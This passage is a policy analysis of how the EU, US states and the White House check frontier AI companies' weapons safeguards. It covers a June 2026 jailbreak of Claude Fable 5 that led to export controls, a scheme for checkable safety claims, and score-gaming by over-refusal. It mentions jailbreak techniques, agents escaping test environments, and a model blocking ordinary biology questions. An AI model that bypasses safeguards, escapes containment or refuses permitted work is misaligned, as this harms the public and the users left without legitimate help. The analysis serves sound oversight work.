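The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act also lets it appoint independent experts to do the testing. Access can be through a programming interface or extend to source code, but the Act does not explicitly mention a version without safeguards, so the Commission should specifically request one for a weapons evaluation.

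Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for breaching the main duties or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Refusing an information request is also finable on its own, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for misleading the Commission about its weapons tests.

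The Commission has so far used the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

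The Commission took a sharper tone after the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. The Office was still analysing the replies to its first requests. Those covered how companies use outside experts and monitor models after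 release, which both bear directly on weapons safeguards.

Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing, and the preamble says this can be internal or external, as appropriate. The Act is therefore less clear than Virkkunen suggested when she described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation. The Code requires outside testing more firmly, with its two exceptions. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that its own red team is enough, and the Commission has not yet ruled on that argument in a formal decision.

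Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt whether the Act covers incidents during testing, since it generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. In a Commission official's view, the Act can apply if a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. When the article appeared, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

Starting with questions is reasonable for a new regulator, and the AI Office calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool. It also has a small new enforcement team, which McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, puts at 38 people, not many more than the number of companies that received requests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation to expand the staff supervising these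 models to at least 160 by 2030. The Office can hire outside evaluators for a biological study, but it still needs staff who can judge the study's quality.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and says how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

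The definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons that contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. It leaves out information that is publicly accessible in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". This rules out other foundation models as a baseline, so a developer cannot dismiss its model's help by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same help.

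SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and dangerous details from what they publish, but they have to justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company. The law does not expressly give the state a right to test a model.

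The law prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. The fine is a weak deterrent for a company with billions in revenue. The company may worry more about the lawsuit, which could bring internal documents into court.

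New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 usually gives them 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

| Duty | EU AI Act with the Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | A summary, where necessary | Yes | Yes |
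| Follow it | Yes, for signatories | Yes | Yes |
| Submit evidence | Framework, Model Reports and incident reports | Summaries of internal risk assessments, and incident reports | Mainly incident reports |
| Have the evidence independently checked | Yes, with exceptions, and the Commission can run its own tests | No | No |
| Largest penalty for a false statement | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

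Illinois SB 315 addresses the gap in the fourth row because it provides for annual audits from 2028. Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures, such as whether the filters ran on every route throughout the year, than to checking its models, which providers now replace every few months.

Two Californian bills concern AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405, as drafted that year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and created a channel for reporting their misconduct. Neither draft would have required developers to undergo an audit. The legal protection in SB 813 would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified, but also a reason to look for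 the most lenient certifier.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

No federal law specifies what an American developer must prove about weapons. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks it. The external audit could range from a few weeks of queries to continuous access, so the commitment is hard to assess until a company discloses the level of assurance.

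An executive order of June 2026 is also voluntary. It invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. This access can last up to 30 days before the models are released to trusted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The order expressly avoids a licensing system, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Within two weeks of signing it, however, the administration required a licence for two models.

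### Three days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards, and Fable 5 went to the public with strong ones. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards. For biological weapons, the case for releasing most leading models now depends on safeguards too. The dispute that followed the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was about cyber attacks.

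On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says that officials consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

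According to a source at Anthropic, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and gave no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing them. Late that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

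The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model on national security grounds (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

### Was the weakness narrow?

Anthropic said that evening that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other models could also find. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

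In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the technique did not give access to any capability specific to Mythos, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions people normally ask when defending their own systems. Nearly 80 security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions and commit to an open, scientific process. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that they argued Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws,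 but "not uniquely good".

Evidence about Fable 5's safeguards also came from AISI. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a launch-day post by AISI's Xander Davies. His team needed only a few hours of access to develop a jailbreak that extracted malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked for tasks with several steps. He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak was still accurate, but on its own it was too reassuring.

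### The government's case

Officials had better reasons for the suspension than they gave in the letter. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards kept that ability from the general public, and a major investor in Anthropic had just told the government that those safeguards had failed. Officials could easily lift a suspension, but they might not be able to undo the damage from an attack on a power grid or a bank.

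David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. A senior official told FOX Business that the company's response had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sources close to Anthropic deny that it ever refused to fix anything. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also mentions a report that the government suspected a group linked to China of using the jailbreak. Nobody has publicly shown the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised it with the company.

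A rough calculation shows where the two sides differed. Let $q$ be the probability that the technique really opened up Mythos-level abilities, $L$ the expected harm per day if it did, and $C$ the daily cost of a suspension, including the cost to people who use the model for defence. On these terms a suspension makes sense if

$$qL > C.$$

With $C$ at $20 million and $q$ at 10 per cent, it makes sense once $L$ exceeds $200 million a day, which is not an absurd figure for a successful attack on critical infrastructure. Anthropic argued that $q$ was close to zero. Officials who had just heard from Amazon and the National Security Agency could reasonably have put it much higher. A test could have narrowed the disagreement within a day or two, but 90 minutes was too short to run one.

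The government's procedure is harder to defend than its caution. It could have told Anthropic in writing what the threat was and asked for a narrower measure first, such as blocking the reported technique or limiting Fable 5 to verified customers for a few days.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a selected group. The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models.

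In a letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic separately promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, share new jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government tests.

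These conditions commit Anthropic to cooperate, but none of them, as reported, sets a standard that its safeguards must meet. A future official could decide that the company had not been proactive enough, and Anthropic would have no agreed standard to cite in response. By contrast, under European law the Commission can order measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also turn commitments that a provider offers into legal obligations.

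Much of the evidence never became public. The letter of 12 June gave no reasons, and the government did not publish the National Security Agency's view of Amazon's findings. The public knows of the favourable opinion from the government's testers at CAISI only through Anthropic's summary. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" (the danger that the models would reach the wrong people) but gave no results. In August, Sexton (2026) wrote in *Check Before Launch* that the administration had not explained its decision or what had made the model safe.

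*Fable's Return and Fallout* also reports complaints that Fable 5, after returning with new safeguards, blocked basic questions in the biological sciences. Whatever the cause, a provider that repairs its safeguards under pressure should repeat its tests on harmless requests in every domain, not just the one in dispute, which here was cyber security.

The episode changed how models are released, though the law stayed the same. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

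The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would give such decisions a legal basis. Licensed private verifiers would inspect developers and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before release whether a model is safe enough, and that developers would pay the verifiers. He wants mandatory vetting and at least $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million now.

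### Evidence that would have settled it

The two sides disagreed about whether the technique gave users of Fable 5 abilities that they could not get from other public models. Somebody could have checked this, but to check it quickly, they needed a test agreed before the launch.

Suppose CAISI and Anthropic had chosen 50 offensive tasks that Mythos 5 could complete and no other public model could, and had kept the list secret. When Amazon's report arrived, CAISI's testers could have spent a day trying the technique on those tasks and adapting it where it failed. If they had completed none, they could have said with 95 per cent confidence that the technique worked on less than 6 per cent of such tasks, which would have strongly supported Anthropic. Had they completed 15, Amodei would have had little justification for keeping the model online.

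The result would still have depended on the testers' skill, but the government would have had a measurement from its own experts instead of having to choose between Amazon's account and Anthropic's.

The two sides would also have had to agree on what result triggers a suspension, who decides, what happens while the test runs, and what the public learns afterwards. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks that covers part of this, but a government would still have to say at which grade it will act.

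A dispute over biological weapons would be harder to settle this way. A computer can test within minutes whether attack code works, but experts with security clearances would have to grade a model's advice on making a pathogen. Grading takes days even with the experts already in place, and a new laboratory trial would take months. A regulator that wants to decide such a case on evidence has to choose the experts, questions, baselines and threshold before the model is released.

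## Policy statements compared with evidence

A test agreed before release can settle a dispute only if the company has made a claim that the test could refute. "Our model refuses to assist with weapons" is too vague for that. If a tester gets ten harmful answers, the company can reply that the requests did not concern weapons, that the tester was an expert, that the model has changed since, or that the filters were off that day. Any of these replies might be true, and the original claim does not exclude them.

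A statement is a checkable claim rather than a promise if some result would prove it false and two people who saw that result would agree that it had.

### The eight fields of a checkable claim

A company can make a policy statement checkable by specifying eight things: the hazard, the actor, the system version, the safeguard settings, the measure and its bound, the tester, an expiry date, and what happens if the claim fails.

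> Until 30 June, the service with system hash H answers fewer than 1 per cent of direct requests for help making or releasing a biological agent that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This applies to anyone without a biology degree who uses an ordinary account, and all filters are on for every customer. An evaluator chosen by the regulator measured the rate on questions the company had not seen, and 1 per cent is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. If a later test exceeds that bound, the company will tell the regulator within 72 hours and limit the service to verified customers until the service passes again.

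Each field needs a document behind it, and a company could satisfy the wording of any of them while missing the purpose.

| Field | Document that would prove it | How to meet the wording and miss the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A list of the kinds of request covered, which cleared experts have reviewed | Leave out the subjects on which the model refuses least |
| Actor | A profile of the people tested or imitated, with their training, money and time | Test beginners and let readers assume that the result covers scientists |
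| System version | Hashes of the weights, filters and prompt, with an attestation from the live service | Test one build and serve another under the same name |
| Safeguard settings | Logs of which filters ran for which customers | Keep the filters on for the public and off on a partner's platform |
| Measure and bound | The number of requests, the grading rules, every result and the margin of error | Report a low rate for direct questions when a known jailbreak defeats the system |
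| Tester | The contract, which shows who paid, what access the tester had and who could edit the report | Hire an outsider, allow a few days and keep the right to approve the text |
| Expiry date | A dated statement and a schedule of retests | Renew the claim on old results after the model has changed |
| Consequence | A rule approved by the board, and a record of each time it applied | Promise a "review", or make the response depend on what competitors do |

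The claimed limit determines how many requests the evaluator has to test. To support, with 95 per cent confidence, a claim that the system answers "fewer than 1 per cent" of requests for weapons help, the evaluator needs 299 separate requests if the system answers none of them, 473 if it answers one and 628 if it answers two. The evaluator has to set the number beforehand, because a company that keeps adding requests until the result looks good will sometimes pass a test it should fail.

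Studies and laws define hazards differently. Gupta and colleagues limited Amazon's study to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, while California's legal definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The study's nuclear scenario covered acquiring and moving material but not producing it. These limits are defensible for a study, but they narrow the claim of "no material nuclear uplift".

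Outside testers already publish some of the details a regulator would need, such as the model version, settings, tester and dates. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio states that it had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the API's biological filters switched off. The model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out that later model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of the method. A regulator would still need proof that the released model matched one of the tested versions, and only OpenAI could commit to what it would do in response to the results.

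### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The first commitment was to have people inside and outside the company red-team new models for several risks, including CBRN weapons. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

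The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI got 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 and Apple 13. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every risk named in the commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another. The lower figure must be right. Eleven companies scored zero and the three best scored two thirds, so the other two can have scored only one third each, and

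$$\frac{3\times\tfrac{2}{3}+2\times\tfrac{1}{3}}{16}\approx 0.17.$$

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, so companies may have done more than they published, and the scores do not show that they broke half their promises. A year after the pledges, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Their answers showed progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and reporting.

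The study also shows how hard it is to check a vague promise. The two scorers agreed on 75.6 per cent of the combinations, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But if each scorer said "yes" about 53 per cent of the time, they would have agreed on about 50 per cent by chance alone. On the usual scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached

$$\frac{0.756-0.502}{1-0.502}\approx 0.51,$$

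which statisticians usually call moderate. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, fit each company's place in the supply chain, and include a way for the public to check.

The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-made audio and images. It was that high partly because several companies passed by making no models of that kind, which met the wording of the requirement without serving its purpose.

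### What model reports leave out

Researchers can use the STREAM standard to check what system cards (also called model reports) include about chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard covers only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test could still score well if the company described the test fully.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers usually assessed each test separately, and then all three agreed on a final judgement. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

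At least one of the three reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but none met the other seven. For their best-documented tests, the OpenAI report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Anthropic report 11 of 23 and the Google report 5 of 19. All three lacked example questions, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and a statement of what evidence would have proved the conclusion wrong.

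Some of these omissions change what a reader would conclude. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. It reported that both scored 59 per cent, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio used its recommended format, which asks for all the correct answers, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44 per cent. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest, though the experts had taken one of those tests in a harder format.

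The companies deserve some allowance, because their reports came out before the standard did and all three graders had helped write it. The sample is also small and more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting is improving. But most of the gaps would have been easy to fill, since a company can copy the number of questions and the experts' scores from the benchmark's paper.

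### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer and broader comparison. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

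The area most relevant to weapons is risk assessment, which includes uplift trials, outside testing and bug bounties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ there, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and the other four failed. The overall grade weights all six areas equally, so a company that went from an F to an A in risk assessment would gain only two thirds of a grade point overall. Other indicators have little to do with weapons, such as whether the company endorsed a statement against building superintelligence or answered the institute's own survey.

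According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral replied that the index does not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download. That is a fair complaint about indicators that assume a hosted service, but it doesn't justify skipping uplift trials, which matter more for a downloadable model because the developer can't add safeguards later.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true, so its grades measure documented practice. A tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, instead tests how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but gives no figure. Gray Swan says that it funds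 its public evaluations itself. It also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, but this doesn't seem to have helped Nvidia's results, since one Nvidia model did worst on resisting hidden instructions.

### An alleged breach in California

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation concerns cybersecurity, but a provider could face a similar one over weapons safeguards.

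According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to guard against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had triggered the high-risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. OpenAI called this a misreading, saying the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

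The Midas Project understood the rule as requiring the extra safeguards for any model with high cyber risk. OpenAI understood it as requiring them for such a model only if it also had long-range autonomy. A company that releases a model with high cyber risk but neither long-range autonomy nor the extra safeguards therefore breaks the rule under the Midas Project's reading but complies under OpenAI's.

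This is only an allegation. The ambiguity helps OpenAI, since SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But OpenAI explained its rule late, in the same document where it applied it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If regulators did the same with safety frameworks, companies would soon write them more clearly.

### Changing the promise

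A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

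Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer pauses alone, less careful competitors will set the pace of development, and the world may be no safer. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but neither has promised to go first. The Future of Life Institute points out that this option would apply only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on terms they could verify.

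The argument has some force, and a company that openly withdraws a pledge it no longer means to keep is behaving better than one that leaves it on its website. The new policy also introduced regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine than the old pledge did. But a pledge to pause is valuable only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. The new condition is also harder to check, because outsiders would need to know how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic is.

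The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and complained of a "moving goalpost". xAI also dropped its limit of one answer per 20 restricted queries. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

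For weapons, Anthropic's rewrite has less immediate effect than critics suggest, because the company still commits to its present chemical and biological protections whatever competitors do. The lost pledge would matter if a future model needed stronger protections that weren't ready. Anthropic has made the last of the eight fields, the consequence, depend on other companies.

A regulator can require a company to judge each model by the voluntary policy in force when testing began. If the company revises that policy, the regulator can also require it to report for a year what the old policy would have required. The regulator cannot stop such revisions, and shouldn't want to, since some are improvements.

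### What can stay secret

Much of the evidence behind a claim that a model does not help people build weapons should not be public, because hazardous test questions and details of the filters would help attackers. Companies also see commercial value in their methods for getting the best performance out of a model.

These are good reasons not to publish, but they don't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator. McCaslin and colleagues built this distinction into STREAM, which lets a company leave a hazardous detail out of its report if it shows the detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement. Companies already accept such arrangements for other risks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about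 how the companies use them, and METR published its conclusions.

Showing evidence in confidence has drawbacks too. A regulator can leak it, and needs secure rooms and staff who understand the material. The public has to trust the regulator's word, which is easier if the outside tester can also comment publicly. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

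Companies probably also keep more secret than they need to. Wang and colleagues found that for each of their questions about protecting model weights, at least one company had published enough to pass. Its rivals could presumably publish as much without helping a thief. Companies could probably also publish example test questions with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in 2024. A single example reveals little, but readers can learn a lot from it about how hard the test is.

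Cost is a better argument for easing the requirements on small providers. The cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme costs about $300,000, which is 0.03 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion a year and 30 per cent for one that earns $1 million. A small firm that builds a product on another company's model should be able to reuse the developer's evidence about the model and prove only what it controls, such as its own filters and customer checks. Any exemption for a small firm that trains its own model should depend on the model's abilities, because the harm a model can do doesn't depend on its maker's revenue.

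Disclosure can also hurt the company that makes it. Critics could discuss the gap in Anthropic's filters because Anthropic reported it, while a rival with the same gap and a less detailed report would have attracted no attention. A regulator can correct for this by judging an unexplained omission more harshly than a failure the company has reported and repaired.

### What happens when the score counts

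If regulators or customers reward a high refusal score, companies will look for the cheapest way to raise it, and the cheapest way is to refuse more of everything. Suppose a filter gives each request a suspicion score and blocks every request above a threshold $t$. Let the scores of legitimate biology requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of hazardous requests the same distribution with mean $d$. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, the shares blocked are

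$$\text{hazardous: } 1-\Phi(t-d), \qquad \text{legitimate: } 1-\Phi(t).$$

With $d = 2$ and a threshold of $t = 1$, the filter blocks 84 per cent of hazardous requests and 16 per cent of legitimate ones. The company can raise the first figure to 98 per cent by lowering the threshold, but the filter then blocks 52 per cent of legitimate requests. Improving the filter until $d = 3$ would let the company reach 98 per cent while blocking only 17 per cent of legitimate requests. Both changes raise the refusal score equally, though lowering a threshold takes minutes and improving a filter may take months. Meta's 98 per cent on BioTIER therefore needed a corresponding figure for legitimate biology requests.

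Restrictions on biology can also burden legitimate users. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports that its writer couldn't get Claude Fable 5 to do anything remotely related to biology, including interpreting some laboratory measurements. This is one user's experience in one summer, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

The other easy method is to train on the test questions or close imitations of them. A company can also raise its score without any training, by testing several versions of a model and submitting the best. Suppose ten versions each have a true refusal rate of 90 per cent, and the company tries each on 100 questions. If their results vary independently, each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the highest will be about 94.6 per cent on average, although that version is no better than the others. McCaslin and colleagues report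 that companies have done this on general benchmarks, and worry that the same could happen with safety tests.

A regulator can make these methods less effective by using fresh questions for each test, counting only the first attempt, and requiring companies to report how often the model refuses legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. It should also set a passing score instead of ranking companies, because under a ranking, a company that already scores 98 per cent still has a reason to refuse more legitimate requests from virologists.
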